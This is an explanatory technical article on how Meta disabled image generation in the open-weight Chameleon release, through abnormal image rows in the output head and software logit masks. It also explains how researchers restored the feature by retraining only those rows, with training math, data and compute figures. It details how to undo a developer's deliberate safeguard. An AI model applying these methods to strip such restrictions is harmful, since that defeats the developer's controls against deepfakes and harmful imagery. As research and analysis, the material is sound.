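# Restoring disabled image output in open-weight multimodal models by finetuning only the image-token output embeddings

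## Image tokens, output embeddings and the text-only release of Chameleon

Chameleon is a family of AI models from Meta that process text and images in one network and were trained to produce both. In June 2024 Meta released two Chameleon models online for researchers, in a version that accepts text and images but writes only text. Within three weeks an academic group had image output working again. Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) reported in *ANOLE* that they had retrained only the small part of the last layer that scores image tokens. Restoring a disabled output means that an outsider uses a model's released files to bring back something the developer trained the model to produce but turned off in the released version.

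An outsider can do this only because the model has open weights. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and they are open when the developer publishes them for download. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can then run, inspect and change the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can block an output there, and users can try to get around the block only through the company's service. Once the weights are on other people's machines, any restriction has to work even against people who can edit the model.

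### From tokens to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In text, a token is usually a word or a piece of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this next-token prediction produces a whole answer.

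The model first looks up each token's input embedding, a list of numbers specific to that token. These embeddings go into the backbone, a stack of transformer layers that combine information from the current position and the positions before it. At each position, the backbone outputs a vector called the hidden state, which encodes what the model has computed about the next token.

A last linear layer, the output head, converts the hidden state into scores. It is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the row for a given token is that token's output embedding. Multiplying the hidden state and the row number by number and adding up the products (the dot product) gives the token's raw score, or logit. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. With $h$ for the hidden state and $w_v$ for the output embedding of token $v$, the logit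 $z_v$ and the probability $p_v$ are

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose a vocabulary had three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lower the third logit to −20 and that token practically never appears, while the other two share its 9 percent. All tokens compete for the same total, so a low enough logit removes a token from the output even though everything before the last step works as it did.

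Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training data. Finetuning continues this training on a finished model, usually with far less data. It can change every parameter, or only a chosen few while the rest stay frozen.

### One image through Chameleon

Tokens can also represent images. If a picture is converted into a sequence of entries from a fixed list, a transformer can read and predict it in the same way as a sentence. In Chameleon, an image tokenizer does this conversion.

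The software first scales the picture so that its shorter side measures 512 pixels and cuts out the central square. An encoder network then reduces the 512 by 512 pixels by a factor of 16 in each direction, which leaves a grid of 32 by 32 positions, or 1,024 in all. Each position holds a vector of 256 numbers that roughly describes one small patch of the picture. Next comes the codebook, a table of 8,192 reference vectors. The tokenizer compares each vector in the grid with the codebook and keeps only the number of the nearest entry. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, write this step as

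$$s_i = \arg\min_j \lVert z_i - C_j \rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is here the encoder's vector at position $i$ (not a logit), $C_j$ is entry $j$ of the codebook and $s_i$ is the resulting code. The picture is now a list of 1,024 whole numbers, each between 0 and 8,191. A lot of detail goes missing on the way. A number in that range takes 13 bits, so the list occupies under 1,700 bytes, against roughly 786,000 for the uncompressed pixels.

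To turn image tokens back into a picture, an image decoder looks up the codebook vector for each token number and converts the grid of vectors into pixels. Developers usually train the encoder, codebook and decoder together to reproduce images, as *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) explains. To adapt Chameleon's tokenizer for watermarking, Jovanović and colleagues changed the decoder and a copy of the encoder, but left the original encoder and the codebook alone. Altering those could have changed what the codes mean, and the language model depends on the meanings it learned in training.

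The 1,024 codes must be mapped to vocabulary entries before they can join the text. vLLM, a software library for serving language models, does this for Chameleon with a table that assigns a vocabulary entry to each image code. Like any other token, an image token then has an input embedding and an output embedding, and it appears in the same sequence as the words around it. In tests by Meta researchers, a captioning request with one picture came to 1,030 input tokens, all but six of which were the picture (Lee, Golden and colleagues, 2024, *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference*).

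One backbone processes the whole sequence. This approach is called "early fusion" because text and images share one representation from the first layer on. The backbone's design largely follows Llama 2, Meta's earlier text model. According to Lee and colleagues, the backbone was trained from scratch on around 10 trillion tokens of mixed text, images and code.

The *Chameleon* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's software library lists the dimensions of Chameleon 7B, the smaller version of the model. The parameter counts in the last two rows are calculated by multiplication.

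| Part of Chameleon 7B | Size |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary, text and image tokens together | 65,536 |
| Image tokens (codebook entries) | 8,192 |
| Tokens per image | 1,024 |
| Longest sequence | 4,096 tokens |
| Layers in the backbone | 32 |
| Hidden state | 4,096 numbers |
| Output head | 65,536 × 4,096, about 268 million parameters |
| Image rows of the output head | 8,192 × 4,096, about 34 million parameters |

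Image tokens thus make up one eighth of the vocabulary. Their output embeddings, the image rows, account for less than half a percent of the model's 7.04 billion parameters (Meta's download page, 2024).

Some language models save memory by using a single matrix both to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. According to its documentation, Chameleon uses two separate matrices. Each image token therefore has one vector that represents it as input and another that the model uses to score it as a candidate for the next position, so changing the image rows of the output head does not affect how the model reads images. With a shared matrix, a developer who damaged the vectors to stop the model from generating images would also have damaged its ability to read them.

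To generate an image, a version of Chameleon with working image output predicts 1,024 image tokens one after another, and the image decoder turns them into a picture. Lee and colleagues measured an average of about 160 seconds per generated image on an Nvidia A100 processor, against about 3 seconds for a caption of 30 tokens. Part of the extra time is spent running the model twice at each step, with and without the user's prompt, and using the difference between the two sets of logits to choose the next token. The same model handled captioning, questions about pictures and image generation without separate finetuning for each.

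At every step, Chameleon chooses the next text or image token using a single output embedding matrix, which has one row per token. The public release restricts image output through abnormal image-token rows in this matrix and through logit masks, which are inference code that keeps the logits of selected tokens low.

### Models with a separate image generator

Many multimodal models of the same period were built from existing parts. Bordes and colleagues describe MiniGPT-5, which starts from a pretrained language model and adds special visual tokens to its output. The transformer layers turn those tokens into feature vectors, which are fed into Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator whose parameters stay frozen. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps to produce an image. Chern and colleagues list DreamLLM, Emu2 and MM-Interleaved as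 other models that depend on a diffusion model to generate images.

This difference determines what a developer can withhold. In the assembled design, the language model only passes a description to the image generator, so a developer can publish the language model alone. People who download it have no image generator, though they could try to attach another one. In Chameleon, a separate decoder network produces the pixels, but it only translates image tokens chosen by the backbone. The same backbone also reads images and writes text, so Meta could not publish a Chameleon that understands images and leave out the layers that had learned to compose them.

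Chameleon's way of handling images is still in use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model that also turns a 512 by 512 image into 1,024 tokens and places the image codes in the vocabulary, after the text tokens and a block of reserved slots. Its codebook has 131,072 entries, sixteen times as many as Chameleon's.

### What Meta released on 18 June 2024

Meta announced the release in *Sharing new research, models, and datasets from Meta FAIR* (2024), together with several other projects from FAIR, its fundamental research group. It said it was publishing "key components" of the 7B and 34B models under a research-only licence, and that both models "were safety tuned and support mixed-modal inputs and text-only output". Meta's download page (2024) calls the 34B model Chameleon 30B, though it lists 34.3 billion parameters.

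According to the copy of Meta's project description in Ecosyste.ms' *chameleon*, the release included, besides the weights, code for running the models, a browser tool for viewing their inputs and outputs, and a set of prompts for human evaluation. To use the weights, researchers had to request access and accept Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024).

Meta wrote, "At this time, we are not releasing the Chameleon image generation model." Given the architecture, this wording is a little misleading because it suggests a second model. Meta actually withheld a set of Chameleon weights with image output intact, which it shared selectively. Jovanović and colleagues, a team from Meta, ETH Zurich and Université Paris-Saclay, needed Chameleon to generate images for their watermarking experiments. The open version could not, so they got the necessary weights directly from Chameleon's developers.

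Meta gave only a brief explanation for withholding image generation. It wrote that it had taken steps to develop the models responsibly but that "we recognize that risks remain", and announced in the next sentence that it was withholding the feature. It did not explicitly connect the two statements, name the risks, or explain why they would be greater for images than for text. Jovanović and colleagues later listed deepfakes, harmful content and intellectual property violations among the general worries about generative models, and these are plausible candidates for the risks Meta had in mind. Meta also hoped that researchers would use the released models to design "new detection and mitigation strategies" for generative models. The words "at this time" left room for a later release, and Hugging Face's documentation likewise describes the image generation module as "not released yet".

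Meta's other announcement that day, the newsroom post *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale* (2024), presents Chameleon as a family of models that can output any combination of text and images. It mentions "key components" and the research licence, but not the text-only output or the safety tuning. The Tom's Guide article *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model* did report that the public model could only generate text and that Meta had deliberately raised its safety levels.

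Meta did not define "safety tuned" or describe the procedure. The term usually means finetuning a model to refuse harmful requests or answer them in a harmless way. The only effect mentioned in the model documentation is refusal, which fits this meaning. Hugging Face notes that Chameleon "was tuned for safety alignment" and advises users who meet a refusal to try a more concrete question instead of an open one.

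Unlike safety tuning, removing image output blocks all images, whatever the request. A user who asks the released Chameleon for a harmless picture of a loaf of bread gets no picture. Safety tuning is meant to respond to content, so a safety-tuned model should explain how to bake bread and decline to explain how to make a bomb, both in text. Either measure can also fail without the other. Someone who gets the model to answer a harmful question still gets only text, and restoring image output does not automatically remove the model's learned tendency to refuse.

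## How image output was disabled

Meta announced that the released Chameleon outputs only text, but did not explain how it had disabled image output. The published files, and the programs other developers wrote to run them, contain several obstacles to image output, some in code and some in the weights. Anyone can delete the code that blocks images, but the damaged weights must be given new values.

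### Logit masks in the software

A logit mask overwrites the logits of the forbidden tokens just before the softmax. With $I$ for the set of image tokens, the probabilities become

$$p_v = 0 \ \text{ for } v \in I, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \notin I} e^{z_u}} \ \text{ for all other tokens}$$

however strongly the model favoured an image token.

llama.cpp is an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers. In llama.cpp's *llama : add support for Chameleon*, the code first computes the logits of the whole vocabulary. It then writes the lowest value that a 32-bit number can hold, about −3.4 × 10³⁸, over 8,192 of them, starting at token number 4. A comment beside these lines describes the step as "required to enable text-only outputs" and adds that it should go once the program supports image output.

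Hugging Face's library had a similar mask, which set the same 8,192 logits to the lowest value in the user's chosen number format. The model's forward pass applied this mask before calculating the training loss, so it affected finetuning as well. Masking made these logits constant, so the image rows received no gradient from them. Retraining the image rows with this code therefore required removing the mask first.

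A later patch to the library removes it and offers four generation modes instead. "Text-only" is the default and blocks the image tokens as before. "Image-only" blocks nearly all other tokens, "interleaved-text-image" allows text and images in turn, and "unrestricted" applies no mask.

Neither mask is part of Meta's weights. The masks don't affect people who load the weights into their own programs, and people who use llama.cpp or the Hugging Face library can remove the masks by editing a few lines of code, with no training data or extra computing power. The comment in llama.cpp presents the mask as a stopgap for an unfinished feature and doesn't mention safety.

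Removing the masks was not enough to restore image output. The Hugging Face patch lifts the fixed mask and adds the code for turning image tokens into pixels, but its documentation still says that the official model "currently only supports text generation". It refers users who want to generate images to finetuned versions such as Anole.

The two programs' code also shows how Chameleon numbers its tokens. The last line of this table comes from llama.cpp's tests of the text tokenizer, where no piece of ordinary text has a lower number.

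| Token number | Use |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8195 | The 8,192 image tokens |
| 8196 | End-image marker |
| 8197 | Begin-image marker |
| 8711 | Placeholder for a picture in the user's prompt |
| 16384 and above | Ordinary text |

The two marker tokens come before and after the 1,024 image tokens of a picture. Neither of the original masks blocked them.

### Abnormal values in the image rows

In *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models* (ICLR Blogposts), Anole's developers describe how they located the obstacle in the weights by elimination. The released Chameleon could describe pictures well, so they concluded that the image encoder and transformer layers were working and that the fault was probably in the output head, the only part after those layers.

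They then plotted the output head as a heatmap, with colour showing the size of each number in the matrix. The values for the image tokens were "noticeably abnormal, as if noise has been added". The anomaly disappeared when the developers retrained the image-token rows, which suggests that it was not just a normal difference between image and text rows. Chern and colleagues do not mention it in their earlier paper.

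The elimination argument has a gap because good captions do not prove that the model's layers can still produce hidden states that predict the next image token. Describing a picture only requires the layers to extract the right information from image tokens, while generating one also requires this prediction. The heatmap is better evidence, but it shows only that the rows look wrong, not how far they are from their original values.

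The developers give the range of image tokens as 4 to 8197, or 8,194 tokens, which is two more than the codebook has entries. The extra two, 8196 and 8197, are the end-image and begin-image markers in Hugging Face's code. The developers evidently counted these markers as image tokens, while llama.cpp counted only the codes. It is unclear whether the markers' rows are also abnormal, since two rows out of 65,536 would be too thin to see on a heatmap.

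Noise in an output embedding has a predictable effect on the logits. If a row changes from $w_v$ to $w_v + n_v$, its logit becomes

$$z_v' = w_v \cdot h + n_v \cdot h$$

Suppose the entries of $n_v$ are random and independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The added term $n_v \cdot h$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma \lVert h \rVert$, where $\lVert h \rVert$ is the length of the hidden state. If that is large compared with the normal differences between image logits, the ranking of the 8,192 tokens becomes close to random. The model picks a wrong token at one position, which becomes part of the context for the next, and after 1,024 such steps the picture is unusable.

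Such noise does not keep image tokens out of the output. It raises about as many logits as it lowers, and the largest of 8,192 random values usually lies almost four standard deviations above the average. With enough noise, some image tokens would score higher than the correct word in an ordinary sentence. This could be one reason why llama.cpp's developers found the mask necessary for text-only output. A simpler possible reason is that a model trained on mixed documents sometimes starts generating an image.

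Meta had no simple way to lower all the image logits through the output head alone. Many linear layers add a constant, called a bias, to each score, and a large negative bias would permanently disable a token. Chameleon's output head has no bias, according to Hugging Face's code, so each logit depends entirely on the dot product. Setting a token's row to zeros would give it a logit of zero, which can be higher than the logits of many text tokens.

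The abnormal rows affect every program that loads the released weights, with or without a mask. Changing the software cannot recover the original values, so to restore image output, an outsider needs either an intact copy from Meta or a way to train new rows.

### Images that close as soon as they open

When the released model starts an image, it produces the begin-image marker and then immediately the end-image marker, with no image tokens between them.

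A mask is enough to explain this behavior, even if Meta never trained it into the model. In pretraining, image tokens always followed the begin-image marker. When the software blocks all image tokens but not the markers, the model has to continue with something else. The end-image marker is a likely choice because it is the only other token that regularly follows image content. Even if its original probability was tiny, it only has to score higher than the text tokens once the image tokens are blocked.

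The other possibility is that safety tuning taught the model to end images immediately, as a kind of silent refusal. This tendency would then be in the weights and persist without a mask. A simple test could distinguish the two explanations by removing the mask, giving the model a begin-image marker and measuring the logit of the end-image marker. Chern and colleagues do not report such a test.

In either case, software can prevent the model from closing the image early. The interleaved mode in Hugging Face's patch checks whether a begin-image marker occurs among the last 1,024 tokens. If so, it allows only image tokens, and the model has to produce exactly 1,024 of them before it can emit the end-image marker or return to text. The patch also blocks the begin-image marker when too little room remains for a complete image.

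This is a logit mask used in the opposite direction. It requires no training, but it only forces the model to choose among the image tokens. With abnormal output-embedding rows, the model would still choose poorly, and the user would get a full-sized picture with little or no recognisable content instead of an empty one.

### Whether the image decoder was in the download

Sources differ on whether Meta left the image decoder out of the release, which would have been another obstacle to image output.

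A user who wanted to test how well the tokenizer reproduces pictures asked on the model's Hugging Face page where to find the decoder's weights (kowaides, *Where is the weight of vqmodel's decoder?*). The reply was that "the VQ decoder was not released by Meta team" and that a different lab had trained one. VQ stands for vector quantization, which the tokenizer uses to match patches to codebook entries.

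Hugging Face's code contradicts this reply. Its script for converting Meta's files to the Hugging Face format copies weights from vqgan.ckpt, a file in Meta's download. The original script skipped every entry with "decoder" in its name, with the comment "we dont do image generation yet". The later patch removes that instruction and loads the decoder from the same file, without using weights from any other source.

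A second project, Alpha-VLLM's *Lumina-mGPT* (2024), confirms that the file contains a working decoder. Lumina-mGPT is a family of image-generating models that uses Chameleon's image tokenizer. According to its installation instructions, Hugging Face's version of Chameleon lacks the decoder, so users need to download "the original VQ-VAE weights" provided by Meta. Those weights are again in vqgan.ckpt.

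Meta's download included the decoder, but Hugging Face's converted copy did not. Someone who had looked only at the converted copy could easily conclude that Meta had withheld it. The remark about a different lab probably refers to Anole, which the patch uses in its examples. But Chern and colleagues made Anole by training part of the output head, not a decoder.

llama.cpp's converted version contains even less. Its conversion script drops the whole image tokenizer, encoder and decoder alike, with a note to restore it when the program supports images. A llama.cpp user therefore could not give Chameleon a picture to read either.

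Fixing either converted version means going back to Meta's original file and adding code that runs the decoder. In the Hugging Face patch, this code enlarges the grid of codebook vectors to the size of the full picture in four steps, doubling width and height each time.

Withholding the decoder would have been a stronger measure than a mask, but it would not have been permanent. Meta had to publish the encoder and codebook because the model needs them to read pictures. An outsider could have encoded a large collection of pictures and trained a new decoder to reconstruct each one from its codes.

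### Deliberate alteration or drift

The abnormal rows are the only one of these obstacles certain to be in the files Meta published. Meta may have altered the rows on purpose before the release, or they may have drifted from useful values while Meta finetuned the model on text.

The training mathematics helps to judge the second explanation. For a position where the correct next token is $y$, the usual loss is $L = -\log p_y$. Its gradient with respect to the output embedding of token $v$, which determines how training changes that row, is

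$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - \mathbf{1}[v = y])\, h$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v = y]$ equals one for the correct token and zero for all others. Training moves the correct token's row towards the hidden state, which raises its logit. It moves every other row away from the hidden state, in proportion to the probability that the model wrongly gave that token.

In text-only finetuning, an image token is never the correct answer, so the gradient for its output row is $p_v h$. The probability $p_v$ is very small because the model has learned in pretraining that image tokens appear only after a begin-image marker. Suppose all image tokens together receive a probability of one in ten thousand at a typical text position. Each then has about 0.000000012 on average. If the model gives the correct word a probability of one half, that word's row moves about 40 million times as far in the same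 step. If the hidden states are of similar length, a million text positions would move an image row only about one fortieth as far as that single update moves the word's row.

Chameleon's training also used z-loss, a small penalty that keeps logits from growing too large. ICLR Blogposts give it as $10^{-5} \log^2 Z$, where $Z$ is the softmax denominator. Its gradient for row $v$ is $2 \times 10^{-5} \log Z \, p_v h$, which contains the same tiny factor $p_v$, so z-loss would not have moved the image rows much either.

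The calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers of large models use optimizers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size. A small but steady gradient can therefore cause steps of almost normal length, unless it is so small that a fixed constant in the formula outweighs it. Without knowing Meta's settings, one cannot rule out drift just because the gradients are small.

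The direction of the changes is a stronger argument because it also holds for Adam. Text-only finetuning pushes all 8,192 image rows away from the same hidden states, so the rows should shift in similar ways. A heatmap should then show bands at the same positions in every row, which would not look like added noise. Weight decay, also common in training, wouldn't look like added noise either, because it shrinks all values towards zero and would make the existing pattern fainter.

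One experiment shows that text-only training can remove a model's image output. ICLR Blogposts describe finetuning all of Anole's parameters on pure text, after which the model could do only text-to-text tasks. But Anole also lost the ability to use images as input, which the released Chameleon kept. Because the training changed the whole backbone, the loss of image output may not have come from the output head. The result makes it reasonable to suspect drift in general, but it does not reproduce what the developers saw in Chameleon.

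A different kind of drift occurred during Chameleon's pretraining. According to the Chameleon paper (reposted by HackerNoon), text and images shared all the model's weights and "competed", which slightly increased the size of each one's values. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so it did not limit this growth. Eventually the values exceeded the range of the number format and training diverged. Test versions without image generation did not have the problem. The mechanism therefore seems to need image tokens as training targets, and text-only finetuning has none.

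Deliberate alteration fits the evidence better. The anomaly is in the only part of the model that is needed for image output but not for image reading or text output. It looks like noise, and it helps enforce the restriction Meta announced. Meta also kept an intact set of weights, so it could damage the public copy without losing the originals. It could have added noise to the trained rows, which would leave traces of the original values, or replaced them with random numbers, which would leave none. A heatmap alone cannot show which happened.

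Meta is not known to have confirmed this. Its announcement mentions text-only output but not the image rows, and its code repository's description gives no reason for the missing feature. A user asked the Chameleon team for image-generation code on Hugging Face (xqwu, in *Code for image generation*), but no one replied. Someone with access to both versions could settle this by subtracting the public image rows from the intact ones. Random differences would point to deliberate noise or replacement, while a shift shared by all the rows would point to drift.

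## Retraining only the image rows of the output head

An outsider can replace the abnormal image rows without knowing how they became abnormal. Chern and colleagues took Chameleon 7B as Meta had published it, froze nearly all of its parameters and trained new values for the rows that score image tokens. Their paper describes this as finetuning "only the logits corresponding to image token ids". Logits are calculated scores, so the training changed the rows of the output head that produce them, as the developers explain more exactly in ICLR Blogposts.

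The image rows have 33.6 million parameters, which is consistent with the paper's figure of "less than 40M". The whole output head has 268 million, so the paper's figure also confirms that the developers did not retrain the text rows.

### One training step

The image tokenizer converts each training picture into 1,024 image tokens, which are both the model's input and the targets it learns to predict. Training leaves Meta's published tokenizer unchanged, so its strengths and weaknesses remain. According to *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), Meta trained the tokenizer on licensed images and doubled the share of pictures with faces to improve face generation, which may skew its performance on other subjects.

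Hugging Face's version of Chameleon represents each picture by 1,024 identical placeholders and replaces them with the real image tokens only inside the model. A training program that copied its answers from the sequence before this replacement would teach the model to predict placeholders. Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*, the guide to a later repetition of the method, therefore tells users to tokenize all pictures beforehand and write the real tokens into the answers.

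The sequence then passes through the frozen backbone. Because the correct tokens are already known, the backbone can process all positions of a picture in one pass, with each hidden state depending only on the tokens up to its position. Generation needs a separate pass for each token.

At each position, the output head scores every token, and the training program computes the same loss as for text, called cross-entropy. With $t$ for the correct next token,

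$$L = -\log p_t = \log \sum_u e^{z_u} - z_t$$

The gradient is the one that governs possible drift during text-only finetuning, but here image tokens are the correct answers. Let $y_v$ be 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. With step size $\eta$, plain gradient descent changes each image row from $w_v$ to

$$w_v - \eta\,(p_v - y_v)\, h$$

and leaves all text rows as they were. The factor $p_v - y_v$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the token's logit, and $h$ is the rate at which that logit changes with its row. The text rows still take part in the softmax, so the image tokens must compete with text for probability even though only one side can change.

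Most software stores the output head as a single matrix, which makes it hard to freeze some rows and train others. A common solution is to compute the gradient for all 65,536 rows and set it to zero for the text rows. Even then, an optimizer with weight decay shrinks the text rows a little at every step, so the program has to turn off weight decay or restore those rows afterwards.

Chern and colleagues describe their training data as images and do not mention captions. Captions would train the new rows on hidden states that reflect a written request. But the backbone already relates words to pictures when it combines the prompt and the unfinished picture into the hidden state, so the rows only have to map that state to scores for the 8,192 image tokens.

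### A model with four tokens

To see what one update does, suppose a very small model has hidden state $h = (1, 2)$ and a vocabulary of two text tokens and two image tokens. The text rows are (2, 0) and (1, 0), and both image rows start at zero. The correct token is the first image token, and the step size is 0.5.

The logits are 2, 1, 0 and 0, so each image token has a probability of 0.083. For the correct token, $p_v - y_v$ is −0.917, so its row moves by 0.5 × 0.917 × (1, 2), or about (0.459, 0.917). The other image row moves by −0.5 × 0.083 × (1, 2).

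| Token | Row before | Probability before | Row after | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (2, 0) | 0.610 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.355 |
| Text B | (1, 0) | 0.225 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.130 |
| Correct image token | (0, 0) | 0.083 | (0.459, 0.917) | 2.29 | 0.476 |
| Other image token | (0, 0) | 0.083 | (−0.041, −0.083) | −0.21 | 0.039 |

The correct token's probability rises from 0.083 to 0.476 in one step, and its loss falls from 2.49 to 0.74. The text tokens lose probability although their rows and logits do not change.

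A second position shows how each image token gets its own pattern. Let the next hidden state be (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the first, and let the other image token be correct this time. Its probability starts at 0.016, because text A has a logit of 4, and one update raises it to 0.157. The update changes nothing at the first position, because the dot product of the two hidden states is zero. Real hidden states overlap, so an update for one patch of a picture also shifts the scores for many others, and training has to find values that work reasonably well for all of them.

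### Why the abnormal starting values do not matter

Training a neural network usually gives no guarantee of finding the best parameters, because the loss can have many local minima and the starting point affects which one training reaches. That would be a problem here because the image rows start as noise or something like it.

Freezing the backbone makes the problem much simpler because the hidden states are fixed, so every logit is a linear function of the image rows. The loss at one position is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of these logits, minus the logit of the correct token. The first term is convex and the second is linear, so the loss is convex in the image rows, and so is its average over all positions. Many settings of the rows may reach the same lowest loss, but training can't get stuck in a local minimum with a higher loss.

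One can check this by moving the image rows in any fixed direction. Let $d_v$ be the direction for row $v$, with $d_v = 0$ for text rows, and let $s$ be the distance moved. The second derivative of the loss at one position is

$$\frac{d^2 L}{ds^2} = \operatorname{Var}_{v \sim p}(d_v \cdot h) \ge 0$$

This is the variance of $d_v \cdot h$ when $v$ is drawn according to the model's probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the loss never curves downward in any direction.

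An outsider therefore does not need Meta's original rows, or even a good guess at them. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches the same lowest loss whether it starts from the abnormal values, zeros or random numbers. The starting point affects only how long this takes. The procedure is multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than transformers, with the hidden states as its measurements and the image tokens as its categories.

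Freezing the text rows also removes an ambiguity. If all rows were trainable, adding the same vector to every row would shift all logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. With the text rows fixed, at most one set of image rows can reach the lowest loss, provided the hidden states span all 4,096 dimensions.

Some rows may still have no finite best value. If an image token never occurs in the training pictures, every update lowers its score, and the loss can keep falling slightly as its row grows. In practice training stops long before this matters much, but if the collection of pictures is small, the lowered scores can stop the model from using rare image tokens.

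Where a minimum does exist, the gradients for each row add up to zero over the training positions:

$$\sum_n p_v^{(n)} h_n = \sum_{n:\, t_n = v} h_n$$

Here $n$ indexes the positions, $h_n$ is the hidden state at position $n$ and $p_v^{(n)}$ is the probability the model gives token $v$ there. The left side is the sum of all hidden states weighted by $p_v^{(n)}$, and the right side is the sum of the hidden states that token $v$ actually followed. The new rows therefore reflect how often each token occurs in the finetuning pictures, and in what contexts. They may differ from the rows Meta removed or damaged, which were trained with the backbone on far more data.

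Convexity guarantees only that training can reach the lowest possible loss on the training pictures. That loss would still be high, and the generated pictures poor, if the frozen hidden states did not contain the information needed to predict the next image token. The guarantee no longer holds when the backbone is also trained, because the hidden states then change with the parameters. The same developers got only striped images when they finetuned the whole model.

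### Data, time and hardware

Chern and colleagues trained on 5,859 images from the art portion of LAION-5B, a public collection of images and texts from the web. At 1,024 tokens each, the images total 6.0 million tokens, less than a millionth of the roughly 10 trillion tokens in Chameleon's pretraining.

Training ran for three epochs, or passes through the data, by which point the loss had levelled off. It took about 30 minutes on eight A100 processors, or four GPU-hours. The 7B model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so a single A100 could do the same work in roughly four hours.

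Most of the saving comes from stopping backpropagation at the output head, so the frozen layers only have to run forwards. Training the backbone would require carrying gradients through all 32 layers. An optimizer such as Adam also keeps two running averages for each trained parameter. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the gradients and averages would take about 84 gigabytes for the full model, compared with 0.4 gigabytes for the image rows.

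Training changes only the image rows of the output head, so the hidden states stay the same. A program could therefore run the backbone once instead of three times, store the hidden states, and train the image rows on them, though Chern and colleagues do not describe doing this. For six million positions, 16-bit hidden states would take up about 49 gigabytes.

Six million tokens is few for 33.6 million parameters. If all 8,192 image tokens were equally common, each would be the correct answer about 730 times per epoch, but its row has 4,096 parameters. Rare tokens get far fewer examples. The method depends on the backbone having already organised its hidden states so that similar continuations lie close together.

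In ICLR Blogposts, pictures from insufficiently trained versions of the model have horizontal breaks, as if two images had been stacked. A picture generated from a prompt for dinosaurs in Times Square has a line across the middle, with similarly coloured dinosaurs above and below it.

The developers suspect that the problem arises because Chameleon generates image tokens row by row from the top. In a grid 32 tokens wide, the patch directly above the current one is 32 positions back in the sequence. A wrong token affects everything generated after it, and if a whole row goes wrong, the rows below may continue from the mistake as though a new picture had begun. This explanation is plausible, but the developers did not test it separately.

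### Moving between text and pictures

After finetuning, the model can score image tokens sensibly, but it must also start and end each image in the right places. It does so with the two marker tokens, which bring a complete image to 1,026 tokens.

In the image-only mode of Hugging Face's patch, the model has to produce an image whatever the prompt. In the interleaved mode, it writes text until it generates the begin-image marker. The mask then keeps the image the right length, but the model's probabilities determine whether and where an image appears.

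The masks also reduce what the image rows have to learn. In the four-token example, the correct image token had a probability of 0.476 after one update. Blocking the two text tokens would raise this to 0.924, because only one other image token would remain. Inside a picture, image tokens can score too low compared with text tokens without causing harm, as long as they are ranked correctly among themselves.

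Chameleon 7B's 4,096-token limit allows at most three pictures in one sequence, which leaves 1,018 tokens for the prompt and all other text. A recipe with a photograph for every step won't fit if it has more than three steps.

Later work used the same structure for longer sequences of text and images. *Thinking with Generated Images* (Chern, Hu et al., 2025) uses Anole as its base model, partly because Anole could produce text and image tokens in one sequence. The paper describes images as blocks of fixed length, for example 1,024 tokens, with special tokens at the transitions. After further finetuning on constructed examples, the models could generate an image, critique it in text and then generate an improved version.

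### Pictures that end too soon

The released Chameleon outputs the end-image marker immediately after the start-image marker. Retraining the image rows makes this less likely, even if the end-image marker's row stays the same. At each of the 1,024 positions inside a training picture, the correct token is an image token, so training raises the logits of suitable image tokens there. This lowers the end-image marker's probability, just as it lowered the probability of the text tokens in the four-token example.

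The marker can still come up early. If its probability were only one in a thousand at each position, a picture would reach its full length of 1,024 tokens about 36 percent of the time, since 0.999^1024 is about 0.36. A picture with fewer tokens does not fill the 32 by 32 grid, so the decoder cannot process it as it is.

How much the finetuning reduces the tendency to close a picture early depends partly on which rows the developers trained. The range they give for image tokens includes both markers. If their training code used the same range and the training sequences contained the markers, the finetuning also taught the model when to open and close a picture. If it updated only the rows for the 8,192 image tokens, the marker rows kept Meta's values, and the finetuning could reduce early closing only by raising the image tokens' scores. In both cases a mask is more reliable, because even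 a well-trained marker row leaves a small probability of closing early at each of about a thousand steps.

### Why sampling works better than the most likely token

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 5 percent comes up about once in 20 draws. Greedy decoding often works well for short factual answers in text because one word is clearly the best continuation.

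Greedy decoding with Anole is likely to produce a blank picture, so Hugging Face's documentation recommends sampling instead. It says the model is biased towards "empty" or background patches, supposedly because most image tokens in the training data represented such patches.

The documentation gives no count to support this, and the effect doesn't require a majority. Plain patches of sky or wall look much the same in many pictures, so a few tokens can cover most of them. Detailed patches vary more and are spread over thousands of tokens. Suppose a background token has a probability of 5 percent at some position and 500 detail tokens share the other 95 percent equally, at 0.19 percent each. Detail is then far more likely overall, but the background token is still the most probable single token. If these probabilities held at all 1,024 positions, greedy decoding would select the background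 token at every position, while sampling would select it at about 51.

They would change, which makes greedy decoding worse, because each background token becomes part of the context for the next prediction. After a few lines of empty wall, more empty wall is a likely continuation, so the model keeps generating it for the rest of the image.

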